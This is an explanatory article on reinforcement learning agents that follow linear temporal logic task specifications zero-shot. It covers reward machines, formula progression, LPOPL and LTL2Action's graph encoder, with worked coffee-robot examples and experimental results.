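# Specification-conditioned policies and zero-shot composition of logical tasks

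## What does it mean to follow a task specification never seen in training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions in some environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward usually encodes one task, so what the agent learns is of little use for any other. Multi-task reinforcement learning aims to train one agent for many tasks, including tasks that nobody had thought of during training. The user needs a way to tell such an agent what to do, and much research uses ordinary language. Another line of work uses a specification, which is a formal statement of the task written as a logical formula or an automaton (a small machine that tracks progress). A specification has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a run of behaviour satisfied it. This exactness also lets a program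 construct the reward for each new task automatically, as Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues point out in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026).

An agent performs a task zero-shot if it does so without further training on that task. A specification "never seen" in training is normally a new formula over familiar basic events, in the same environment the agent trained in. A robot that trained with the events "coffee", "office" and "plant" can receive a new combination of the three, but not an instruction about a stapler.

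### States, actions and values

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

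A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the agent starts in s and follows π]

The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. For an optimal policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

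The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An agent that knows this function can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. In practice, the agent knows neither P nor R at the outset. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimate of Q(s, a) after every step, moving it a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimated Q-value at the next state. If the estimates are stored in a table, they converge to the optimal Q-function, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Any large environment requires a neural network in place of the table, and convergence is then no longer guaranteed.

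### Writing a task as a formula

A robot's state may be a grid position, a camera image or a list of joint angles, but people describe tasks in other terms. Atomic propositions and a labelling function connect the two descriptions. An atomic proposition is a basic event that is true or false at each moment, such as "the agent is at the office". A labelling function L maps each state to the set of atomic propositions true in that state. As the agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, it produces a trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and the specification is a condition on that trace.

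Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators over time to "and", "or" and "not". Pnueli introduced it in 1977, and engineers first used it to verify software and hardware.

| Formula | Reading | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true one step later |
| F p | eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | always p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

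Only X and U are strictly necessary. F p is short for "true U p", and G p for "not F not p".

One example will serve throughout. An office robot must fetch coffee and then reach the office, without stepping on a plant on the way:

(not plant) U (coffee and ((not plant) U office))

The outer "until" keeps the robot off the plants until it has coffee, and the inner one keeps it off them from then until it reaches the office. The task is a variant of one that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, set in a small grid world, where the agent picks up coffee by stepping on a marked cell and breaks decorations if it walks over them. Their automaton for it has four states, and so does this one:

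| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | coffee | Has coffee |
| Start | plant | Failed |
| Has coffee | office | Done |
| Has coffee | plant | Failed |

Any other event leaves the automaton in its current state, and the automaton never leaves "done" or "failed". The robot receives a reward of 1 on the step into "done" and 0 on every other step. The table applies only when no cell holds two objects.

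Because the formula is exact, it requires only what is written. The robot may trample every plant in the building once it has delivered the coffee. It would satisfy the formula even if a plant stood on the office cell, because "until" restricts only the steps before arrival. The 2018 automaton has the same loophole. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a longer treatment, closes this loophole by making the last transition fire only if the agent reaches the office and breaks nothing there.

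### Why the robot's position is not enough

The coffee task breaks the Markov assumption because its reward depends on the history. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives an example from the version without obstacles. The agent starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, then goes down twice to the office at (4, 4) and receives a reward of 1. If it had gone straight down from the start, it would have made the same last move into the same cell but received no reward.

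At (4, 6), the agent should go left if it has no coffee and down if it does. A deterministic policy that looks only at the position must take the same action on both visits, so it can never produce this route.

One remedy is to give the policy the entire history, but histories grow with every step. The automaton offers a much smaller memory. All that matters about the past of the coffee task is which of four states the automaton has reached, so the agent can treat the pair (s, u), environment state and automaton state, as its state. When the robot moves from s to s′, the automaton moves from u to u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), where δ is its transition table. The pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process, the product of environment and automaton:

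P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

In the product, rewards depend only on the step from one pair of environment state and automaton state to the next. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected reward in the product as in the original task, so Q-learning and related algorithms apply unchanged. With a four-state automaton, a grid of 100 cells becomes 400 pairs. A program can run the automaton alongside the environment and update it after each step instead of building the product in advance. The method covers every task whose relevant history a finite automaton can summarize. This excludes tasks that require unbounded counting, such as checking that the robot has visited the kitchen exactly as often as the office.

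The coffee task ends after finitely many steps, in success or failure. A formula is co-safe if a finite run can establish that it is satisfied, and *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) uses only co-safe formulas. Other tasks never end. For example, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), describes a patrol in which a robot must keep returning to each of two offices forever. For such tasks, a Büchi automaton replaces the final "done" state with accepting states that an infinite run must visit infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.

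### One policy for many formulas

Everything so far concerns a single formula. The multitask problem begins with a probability distribution D over formulas and asks for one policy π(a | s, φ), with the formula φ as an additional input, that maximizes

E[1 if τ satisfies φ, otherwise 0], with φ sampled from D and τ a run of the policy on φ

In words, the policy should have the highest possible probability of satisfying a formula drawn at random from D. The policy also needs a record of progress, which can come from the automaton state or from rewriting the formula as events happen. Training typically samples a formula at the start of each episode and rewards the agent for satisfying it. The test uses formulas from outside the training set. The objective does not guarantee good results on these formulas, because it is an average over D, and a policy can score perfectly on it while failing every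 formula to which D assigns zero probability. Test performance therefore depends heavily on how the test formulas differ from the training ones, for instance in length or depth of nesting.

*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark suite for this problem, reports the plain mean over a fixed set of tasks so that failures on hard tasks are not discarded as outliers. It computes uncertainty over independently trained policies, because one policy's scores on different tasks are correlated.

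The training signal often departs slightly from the stated objective. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, discount every time step, which favours quick solutions, and they acknowledge that the result need not have the highest probability of success. Suppose γ = 0.99 in the coffee task. A careful route that always delivers the coffee after 60 steps has an expected return of about 0.55. A shortcut that delivers after 30 steps in nine runs out of ten, and ends on a plant in the tenth, has about 0.67. Discounted training therefore favours the shortcut, although the careful route is more likely to satisfy the formula. Jackermeier and Abate also describe an alternative that discounts only visits to accepting states and ignores the steps between them. This is closer to the stated objective, but it gives the policy no incentive to be quick.

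There are too many possible formulas to train a separate policy for each one. Suppose the vocabulary has ten propositions and a task is to make some of them true in a given order, without repeats. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 tasks with three steps, 10! = 3,628,800 with all ten, and 9,864,100 across all lengths from one to ten. At one minute of training per task, the whole set would take almost 19 years, and it includes no task with an "or", a repeat or anything to avoid. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021), an early system that takes formulas as input, works with sets of up to 10³⁹ tasks.

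The number of possible conditions within a single step grows even faster. In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) count 2 to the power 2ⁿ distinct Boolean conditions over n propositions. That is 256 for three propositions and 2¹⁰²⁴, a 309-digit number, for ten. A task may require the agent to reach any one of these conditions while maintaining any other.

Sharing experience between tasks helps with training but does not by itself let an agent follow a specification it has never seen. The 2018 algorithm for the office grid world learns one Q-function per automaton state. For three tasks (coffee delivery, a patrol of four places, and delivery of both coffee and mail), it keeps 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 Q-functions and updates all of them from every step the agent takes. When the Q-functions are stored as tables, the algorithm provably converges to an optimal policy for each task.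 But a fourth task added after training has automaton states with no Q-function. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that the automaton couples the policy to one formula, so even changing which items a warehouse robot should collect requires training again.

### Conditioning and composition

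Researchers have developed two main answers. The first is the specification-conditioned policy, a single neural network that takes the environment state and a representation of the formula or automaton as input and outputs an action. Training on many formulas is supposed to teach the network how each part of a specification affects what it should do, so that it acts sensibly on new combinations of familiar parts, but whether it does has to be tested empirically. Abate and colleagues note that there are infinitely many automaton states and that the network can encounter only finitely many in training. The representation therefore has to place tasks that call for similar behaviour close together.

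The second answer is composition. The agent learns value functions or skills for a few simple tasks, and a fixed rule combines them into behaviour for a new one. If the robot has one Q-function for reaching coffee and another for reaching the mail room, a natural rule for "coffee or mail" is to take the larger of the two values for each action and choose the action that scores highest. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such rules for "and", "or" and "not" give optimal policies with no further learning. Their theorem requires a richer value function, which records how to reach every goal and not only the nearest. The tasks must also share the same deterministic environment and differ only in their rewards at the goals.

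Ordering skills in time is a separate problem, and simply executing one skill after another fails on the running example. A robot that has learned "reach the coffee machine" and "reach the office" as separate skills may cross a plant during either one, because neither skill accounts for plants. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this problem in *Skill Machines* with a robot that must visit a button and then a cylinder while staying out of a blue region. They solve it by learning skills that also keep track of what the robot has touched along the way.

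Composition is attractive because a theorem can cover tasks nobody trained on, and no one has such a theorem for a neural network reading an unfamiliar formula. But the theorem holds only under its assumptions. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) gives a counterexample for environments with random transitions, where each set of desired goals may need its own optimal policy. With ten goals, that is up to 1,024 policies, and composition was meant to avoid such growth. The two approaches also overlap in practice. Some systems split a formula into subgoals and pass them one at a time to a conditioned policy, and skill machines use an automaton to decide which combination of skills to run next.

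Nearly all of this work assumes that the agent has the correct labelling function from the start, with a detector supplied for each proposition. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, call this an "unrealistic assumption" and train a network to infer the labels from images and rewards. Labelling errors matter because both the reward and the record of progress depend on the labels. If the detector misses a plant that the robot breaks, the automaton stays in "has coffee" and the robot still collects its full reward at the office.

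## How does rewriting a formula as events happen let tasks share learning?

An agent can track its progress on a task without an automaton by rewriting the task's formula after every step into what remains to be satisfied. This technique, called formula progression, comes from research on planning. *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) describes TLPLAN, a planner that tried sequences of actions starting from the initial state. A user could give it advice as a temporal formula, such as never to dismantle a tower of blocks that already fits the goal. TLPLAN rewrote the formula after each action, and when the result was "false" it abandoned every plan that began with the actions tried so far.

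### The rewriting rules

Let σ be the set of atomic propositions true at the current step, and prog(σ, φ) the result of rewriting φ.

| Formula | Rewritten formula |
|---|---|
| p | true if p is in σ, otherwise false |
| not φ | not prog(σ, φ) |
| φ and ψ | prog(σ, φ) and prog(σ, ψ) |
| φ or ψ | prog(σ, φ) or prog(σ, ψ) |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | prog(σ, φ) or F φ |
| G φ | prog(σ, φ) and G φ |
| φ U ψ | prog(σ, ψ) or (prog(σ, φ) and φ U ψ) |

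Under the rule for "φ until ψ", either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole requirement passes to the next step. Bacchus and Kabanza prove that a trace satisfies φ from step i onwards exactly when it satisfies prog(σᵢ, φ) from step i + 1 onwards.

The coffee task needs two abbreviations, O for the last leg and C for the whole task:

O = (not plant) U office

C = (not plant) U (coffee and O)

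When the robot steps onto the coffee machine, the rules give

prog({coffee}, O) = false or (true and O) = O

prog({coffee}, C) = (true and O) or (true and C) = O or C

The second result, "O or C", is correct but simplifies to O. Any run that satisfies C avoids the plants until it has coffee and then until it reaches the office, so it also satisfies O. If the robot steps on a plant instead, both halves of the rewritten C are false, so C becomes "false". On any other cell, C stays the same. Once the formula is O, reaching the office turns it into "true" and stepping on a plant turns it into "false". The robot can therefore meet four formulas (C, O, true and false), which match the four states of the automaton for this task.

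### Why simplification matters

Suppose a program removes only the constants "true" and "false". After the first coffee, the formula is "O or C". If the robot waits on the coffee cell, the formula becomes "O or (O or C)", then "O or (O or (O or C))", and keeps growing without end, though its meaning stays the same. Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, point out that the set of reachable formulas can be infinite, and use the classical remedy of propositional equivalence. As defined in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026), propositional equivalence treats each outermost temporal subformula as a plain true-or-false variable and merges formulas that are then equal by Boolean logic, which removes the repeated copies of O.

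The set is then finite, but it can still be huge. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), which deals with LTL on finite traces, represents each rewritten formula as a set of clauses, where each clause is a set of basic formulas. With b basic formulas there are 2ᵇ possible clauses, and so at most 2 to the power 2ᵇ rewritten formulas, which is 65,536 when b is 4.

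Boolean logic alone cannot reduce "O or C" to O, because it treats O and C as unrelated variables. This does no harm in a single task, but it causes a problem when there is a second task, such as the mail task M = (not plant) U (mail and O). Once the robot has the mail, the unsimplified remainder is "O or M". This is the same job that remains after fetching coffee, but a program that compares the two remainders as text treats them as different tasks. Recognizing that they are equivalent requires reasoning about time, and no known method does that quickly in the worst case.

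Bacchus and Kabanza deliberately left out such reasoning so that, quantifiers aside, the time for one rewriting step grows only linearly with the length of the formula. As a result, their procedure fails to detect some formulas that no run can satisfy, such as "F (coffee and not coffee)", which rewrites to itself forever. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that progression finds every verdict a finite trace can justify, provided the simplifier is powerful enough. In their LTL2Action system, Vaezipoor and colleagues simplify the formula after each step with Spot, a software library for temporal logic.

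### The remaining formula as memory

Applying the theorem at every step shows that a whole run satisfies the original formula exactly when the rest of the run satisfies the remaining formula. Two histories that end in the same environment state with the same remaining formula therefore have the same chance of success, so the remaining formula can replace the automaton state. The reward is Markovian over pairs (s, φ) of environment state and remaining formula, because it is 1 on the step that turns the formula into "true" and 0 otherwise. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for these pairs is optimal for the original task.

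So far this only reproduces what an automaton does. It becomes useful with several tasks, because the formula O means the same thing in every task, while an automaton's state number has meaning only within that automaton. The reward-machine algorithm, which uses 13 Q-functions for three office tasks, keeps separate Q-functions for "has coffee" in one automaton and "has coffee and mail" in another, although the robot should do the same thing in both. Identifying these cases by their remaining formulas makes them the same case.

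### LPOPL, step by step

*Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2018) brought progression to multi-task reinforcement learning with an algorithm called LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning (LPOPL). LPOPL starts from a fixed list of co-safe formulas. Before any training, it progresses each formula through every possible set of true propositions, adds any new formulas that result, and repeats this until no more appear. It discards "true" and "false", which need no further action, and creates one Q-function for each remaining formula.

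The collection for the coffee and mail tasks is C, M and O, so the two two-stage tasks need three Q-functions instead of four. The paper's example is the pair F(b and F c) and F(d and F c), which share the remainder F c. Even in this example, applying the rules literally turns the first formula into "F c or F(b and F c)" after b, so the sharing depends on simplifying that result to F c.

In each episode LPOPL picks a task from the list and progresses its formula as the agent moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value for the current remaining formula, and occasionally a random one. After a step from s to s′ by action a, LPOPL updates the Q-function of every formula ψ in the collection, including those that have nothing to do with the current episode:

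Q_ψ(s, a) ← Q_ψ(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q_ψ′(s′, a′) − Q_ψ(s, a)], where ψ′ = prog(L(s′), ψ)

Here α is the learning rate, and r is 1 if ψ′ is "true" and 0 otherwise. LPOPL leaves out the term with the maximum if ψ′ is "true" or "false", or if the agent has reached a dead end in the environment, because no further reward is possible. The table shows the value each Q-function moves towards after four kinds of step.

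| The robot steps onto | Target for C | Target for M | Target for O |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | γ · max Q_O | γ · max Q_M | γ · max Q_O |
| mail | γ · max Q_C | γ · max Q_O | γ · max Q_O |
| office | γ · max Q_C | γ · max Q_M | 1 |
| plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that enters the office by chance while looking for coffee gains nothing in its current task, but it learns something about O, and therefore about the second half of both tasks. These updates are valid because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the best behaviour for one task from actions chosen for another, as long as actions have the same effects in both.

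The coffee entry in the C column also lets the later part of a task influence how the robot does the earlier part. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, and another is 4 steps from both. A skill trained only to reach coffee takes the robot to the nearer machine, so it delivers after 14 steps, which has a discounted value of about 0.25 with γ = 0.9. The Q-function for C includes the value of what follows, so it assigns a higher value to going to the other machine, which allows delivery after 8 steps and has a discounted value of about 0.48.

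Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that LPOPL with Q-tables converges to an optimal policy for every task on its list. However, the collection can grow exponentially with the length of a formula. A task of visiting ten rooms in a fixed order has ten remainders, counting the task itself. If the rooms can be visited in any order, any non-empty subset may be left to visit, so there are 1,023 remainders. The researchers report that this exponential growth did not occur in practice.

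### The 2018 experiments

The experiments used small grid maps modelled on the game Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and uses them at places such as a toolshed or a factory. The ten tasks came from earlier work by Andreas and colleagues. Five of the maps were random. Toro Icarte and colleagues picked the other five, the "adversarial" maps, from 1,000 random ones by choosing those where solving each subtask separately gives the longest route relative to the best overall route. They ran each algorithm three times per map, for 100,000 training steps, and measured the average discounted reward over the ten tasks, scaled so that the optimum is 1.

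The experiments compared LPOPL, which used a small neural network for each formula, with three other methods. DQN-L used one network per task, which took the state and the remaining formula as input, but did not split tasks into shared parts. HRL-E learned one option (a skill such as "get wood", with a stopping condition) per proposition and a controller that chose among the options. HRL-L did the same but excluded options that could not advance the formula.

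In the first experiment, every task was a fixed sequence of steps. To make a bed, for example, the agent had to get wood, use the toolshed, get grass and use the workbench. LPOPL reached the optimum on all ten tasks, while HRL-L settled on worse solutions, most clearly on the adversarial maps. LPOPL improved about as fast as HRL-L at the start, even though it had to learn 27 Q-functions compared with HRL-L's 8 option policies.

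The second experiment dropped unnecessary ordering, so the agent could collect the grass at any point before using the workbench. This raised the best achievable reward by 8%. LPOPL now learned 34 Q-functions and again reached the optimum. The third experiment added a safety rule that the agent must be in a shelter at night. Being outside at night made the formula false. These tasks were much harder, and the experimenters let training move on from a task once the agent succeeded in 50% of attempts, instead of the usual 90%. LPOPL still did best.

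The adversarial maps favour LPOPL by design, though it also did best on the random maps. Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute its lead over DQN-L mainly to the decomposition into subtasks, and leave open whether it would still beat the option-based methods in more complex environments. All the tests used the same tasks and maps as training, so they measure how well an agent learns a known list of tasks and provide no evidence about unseen formulas.

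### Formulas outside the collection

LPOPL also learns some unlisted tasks. An agent that has learned to visit ten rooms in any order has a Q-function for each of the 1,022 smaller sets of rooms, because each set is a remainder of the full task, left after the agent has visited the other rooms. LPOPL has Q-functions only for the listed tasks and their remainders.

Suppose a user asks the robot trained on C and M to fetch coffee and then go to the mail room, avoiding plants throughout. The robot has been to both places, but it has no Q-function for this formula. The Q-function for C rates routes to coffee by how well they continue to the office, and none of the robot's Q-functions treats the mail room as a final destination. Replacing the tables with neural networks does not help, because each network receives only the environment state. The formula only determines which network is used, and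 a new formula has no network. LTL2Action avoids this by feeding the remaining formula into a single network.

In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues measured the effect by training LPOPL on 50 tasks of mixed types and testing it on sets of 100 new ones. LPOPL did worse than a policy of random moves because it attempted nothing outside its collection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, since LPOPL was not designed for such transfer. They included it as a lower bound for their own method, which reuses the skills LPOPL learns.

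Adding a task later requires little new learning. For "tea, then office", the robot needs only one new Q-function, for the first leg, because the rest is O, which it already knows. That Q-function still has to be trained, so this is not zero-shot. *Exploiting Contextual Structure to Generate Useful Auxiliary Tasks* (2023) enlarges the list of learned tasks in advance by generating extra tasks and learning them from experience gathered on a single given task.

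### Tasks that never end

The formula G F mail requires a robot to keep returning to the mail room forever. When the robot is in the mail room, the rules give "true and G F mail", which simplifies to the original formula. Anywhere else they give "F mail and G F mail", which also simplifies to the original, because a robot that keeps returning forever must return at least once. The formula never changes, so it never becomes "true", and the reward is 0 at every step whether the robot patrols perfectly or stands still.

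The task itself causes this, because no finite run can settle whether the robot will keep returning. The formula "G not plant" can at least become "false" when the robot steps on a plant, which could trigger a penalty, but no finite number of careful steps turns it into "true". *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) makes the broader criticism that a single running list of remaining requirements obscures how the agent is meeting the specification. In the patrol, the simplified formula is the same after one visit as after a thousand. A Büchi automaton marks visits with accepting states, so each visit can earn a reward. Of the six methods that Jackermeier and colleagues implement in their benchmark suite, only LTL2Action, which relies on progression, does not support endless tasks.

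## How can a neural network read a logical formula?

A neural network takes a fixed number of numerical inputs, but a formula can have any length. The symbols are easy to convert to numbers. If the vocabulary has ten symbols, counting both operators and propositions, each becomes a list of ten numbers with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere (a one-hot vector). It is harder to combine these vectors in a way that reflects the formula's structure, which matters because "(not plant) U office" and "(not office) U plant" contain the same symbols but describe different tasks.

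A formula's structure is its syntax tree, which has operators at the inner nodes and propositions at the leaves. The coffee task, (not plant) U (coffee and ((not plant) U office)), has a tree of nine nodes. The outer "until" is the root, with "not" as its left child and "and" as its right child.

### A network in the shape of the formula

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, turn the tree into a network. Each node becomes a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that carries a vector from one time step to the next. All copies of a symbol share their weights, so the coffee task uses nine units but only six sets of weights. A new formula with familiar symbols can reuse these weights and only needs its units connected differently. At every time step, each unit receives features of the robot's surroundings, a message based on its parent's previous state and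 messages based on its children's new states. The root's new state determines the action. Nothing in the training data defines "until". The hope is that, because its unit appears in thousands of formulas, the unit will earn reward only if it acts as "until" in all of them.

This policy needs memory because neither the formula nor the wiring changes during the episode. Only the recurrent state can record that the coffee part is finished.

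Kuo and colleagues tested the network in two domains, Symbol and Craft. Symbol has no environment, and the agent must produce a sequence of 15 symbols that satisfies the formula. Most random formulas are trivial in this domain, so the researchers kept only those that at most 0.0001% of possible sequences satisfy. Craft is a small Minecraft-like grid. The training formulas had up to 10 elements (operators and propositions), and the test formulas were all new. The table gives success rates by number of elements.

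| Agent | Symbol, 1–10 | Symbol, 10–15 | Symbol, 15–20 | Craft, 1–10 | Craft, 10–15 | Craft, 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 90% | 60% | 39% | 67% | 52% | 57% |
| Formula but no memory | 1% | 2% | 4% | 31% | 19% | 19% |
| Memory but no formula | 15% | 10% | 12% | 48% | 38% | 31% |

An agent with memory that never received the formula did better than one that received it but had no memory. The last row also shows that many Craft tasks were easy, since an agent with no instructions completed almost half of the shorter ones. Success on new formulas depended heavily on the number of training formulas. In Symbol, it rose from 65% with 1,000 training formulas to 90% with 10,000.

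### LTL2Action

In LTL2Action, Vaezipoor and colleagues use formula progression to rewrite the formula after every step, and the policy receives what remains of it as an input. A robot that has its coffee receives a different formula from one that does not, so the policy needs no memory of its own. They note that learning with hidden information, as Kuo's network must, is much harder in the worst case.

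Each time step runs as follows:

1. Event detectors report which propositions are true.
2. A program progresses the formula and simplifies it.
3. An encoder turns the remaining formula into a vector of 32 numbers.
4. A separate network turns the robot's observation into another vector.
5. A policy network takes both vectors and outputs an action.

The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the formula becomes "true" or −1 if it becomes "false", and the reward is 0 otherwise. The policy learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Unlike LPOPL, LTL2Action can at least compute a vector for any new formula over its vocabulary.

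### Message passing on the coffee task

The encoder is a graph neural network, which stores a vector for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The graph here is the syntax tree, with edges pointing from child to parent. There are four types of edge: from the only child of an operator such as "not", from a left child, from a right child, and from each node to itself. Every node v starts with the one-hot vector of its symbol, x_v(0), and the update is

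x_v(t + 1) = tanh( Σ_r Σ_u W_r · x_u(t) / |N_r(v)| )

Here r runs over the edge types, N_r(v) is the set of nodes with an edge of type r into v, and u runs over that set. W_r is a learned weight matrix, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. In a syntax tree, no node has more than one incoming edge of each type, so the division has no effect. For the inner "until" of the coffee task, the first update is simply

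x_until(1) = tanh( W_self · x_until(0) + W_left · x_not(0) + W_right · x_office(0) )

The separate matrices for left and right let the network distinguish "(not plant) U office" from "office U (not plant)". The encoder also attaches each node's original one-hot vector to every message, which Vaezipoor and colleagues found works better.

Information climbs one edge per update, and the root's final vector represents the whole formula. In the coffee task, the root receives information in this order:

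| Update | Nodes whose information first reaches the root |
|---|---|
| 1 | the outer "not", "and" |
| 2 | the outer "plant", "coffee", the inner "until" |
| 3 | the inner "not", "office" |
| 4 | the inner "plant" |

LTL2Action performs eight updates with the same four matrices, so the last four updates process information that has already arrived. When the robot picks up the coffee, the formula shrinks to (not plant) U office, which has four nodes. Messages only travel upwards, so the vector for this shorter formula is the same as the inner "until" had at the end of the earlier computation.

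Anything more than eight edges below the root has no effect on the vector. In a chain of six "untils" built like the coffee task, the final goal is 11 edges down, so it cannot influence the agent's first moves. Vaezipoor and colleagues report that this did not seem to matter in their experiments, since progression removes completed parts and brings later goals closer to the root.

### Pre-training without physics

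Learning to interpret formulas while also learning to move is difficult, so Vaezipoor and colleagues first train the encoder in an environment called LTLBootcamp. It has a single state, and each action makes one proposition true for one step. The best choice for the coffee task is "coffee" and then "office", while "plant" ends the episode with a reward of −1. Discounting favours short solutions. The policy attached to the encoder has no hidden layers, so the encoder has to do most of the processing. The researchers then discard that policy and continue training the encoder in the real environment. The pre-training formulas must come from the same distribution as the later tasks. Kuo's network does not allow this kind of pre-training, because its units process the formula and the surroundings together.

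### LetterWorld and ZoneEnv

The experiments introduced two environments that later work has reused. One is LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each on two squares. The letters are the propositions. The agent sees the whole grid from its own position, moves one square at a time and has 75 steps. Jackermeier and Abate add that an agent leaving one side of the grid reappears on the opposite side.

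ZoneEnv is a walled plane with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours, and the colours are the propositions. The robot steers and accelerates continuously, senses the zones by simulated lidar (a laser distance sensor) and has 1,000 steps per episode. The positions of the zones and the robot change in every episode. In the version used by Jackermeier and Abate, touching a wall ends the episode with a penalty.

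Two random generators produced the tasks. A partially-ordered task has one to four sequences, each with one to five goals, and the agent may interleave the sequences. No action can make such a task fail. An avoidance task has one or two chains of "untils", each with one to three goals and something to avoid on the way to every goal. There are over 970 million avoidance tasks. The avoidance generator never uses a proposition twice in one task, so it could not produce the coffee task, which mentions the plant twice.

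### What the 2021 experiments found

The table shows average total reward in LetterWorld over 30 training runs. The larger tests increased the longest avoidance chain from three goals to six, or used three chains instead of at most two. For partially ordered tasks, they increased the length of a sequence from at most five to 15, or the number of sequences from at most four to 12. The sequence encoder is a GRU that processes the formula symbol by symbol. The myopic agent sees only whether making each proposition true now would advance the task, ruin it or do neither.

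| Agent | Avoidance | Longer chains | More chains | Partially ordered | Longer sequences | More sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph encoder, pre-trained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Graph encoder | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Sequence encoder | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Sequence encoder, memory instead of progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
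| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Progression made the largest difference on avoidance tasks with more chains, where the sequence encoder scored 0.58 with it and −0.35 without it. The agent without progression relies on memory, as Kuo's agent does, but it lacks that agent's modular structure, so the comparison does not test Kuo's design.

The graph encoder outperformed the sequence encoder mainly on longer chains and sequences. With more chains or sequences in parallel, the two encoders did about equally well. The test with longer avoidance chains was easier than training in one respect, because it used a single chain while about half of the training tasks could have two. Failures count as −1 in avoidance tasks, so the scores are not success rates. A score of 0.64 could mean 82% successes and 18% violations.

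Pre-training made both encoders learn faster but hardly changed the final scores, except on tasks with more chains. The myopic agent completed nearly all partially-ordered tasks, but took longer. On tasks of familiar size, its discounted reward was 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the pre-trained graph encoder. These rewards correspond to about 15 and 12 steps, respectively.

In ZoneEnv, the researchers used only single chains of one or two goals, because longer chains gave the robot too little reward to learn from. LTL2Action solved almost all of these short tasks, but the myopic agent and the agent without progression often ran out of time.

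A small additional experiment tested letters absent from training. One-hot vectors cannot handle new letters, so the researchers gave each letter a random vector of three numbers, used in both the grid and the formula. On avoidance tasks with only new letters, the agent scored 0.61, compared with −0.37 for random moves. It had apparently learned to match symbols in the formula to symbols in the grid.

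These results were strong in 2021. LTL2Action handled formulas of up to 210 symbols, while earlier systems had handled at most about 20. In 2026, Jackermeier and colleagues found that newer methods clearly outperform it, even on simple tasks.

### One task, many trees

According to Jackermeier and colleagues, the main drawback of the approach is that the policy has to learn what the temporal operators mean. The one-hot vector for "until" contains no information about time, so the network must learn from rewards alone that the left side restricts the robot only until the right side becomes true. Nothing ensures that it applies this rule correctly in an unfamiliar formula.

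A second problem is that formulas with the same meaning can have different trees. "F (coffee and F office)" describes the same task as "F coffee and F (coffee and F office)", but the first tree has five nodes and the second has eight. LTL2Action's encoder uses different weights for left and right children because the order matters for "until", so it also gives "coffee and mail" and "mail and coffee" different vectors unless the simplifier puts them in the same order. Tasks that begin alike can also have trees with different roots. Abate and colleagues observe that "F red" and "F red and F G yellow" should have similar vectors, since both require the robot to reach red.

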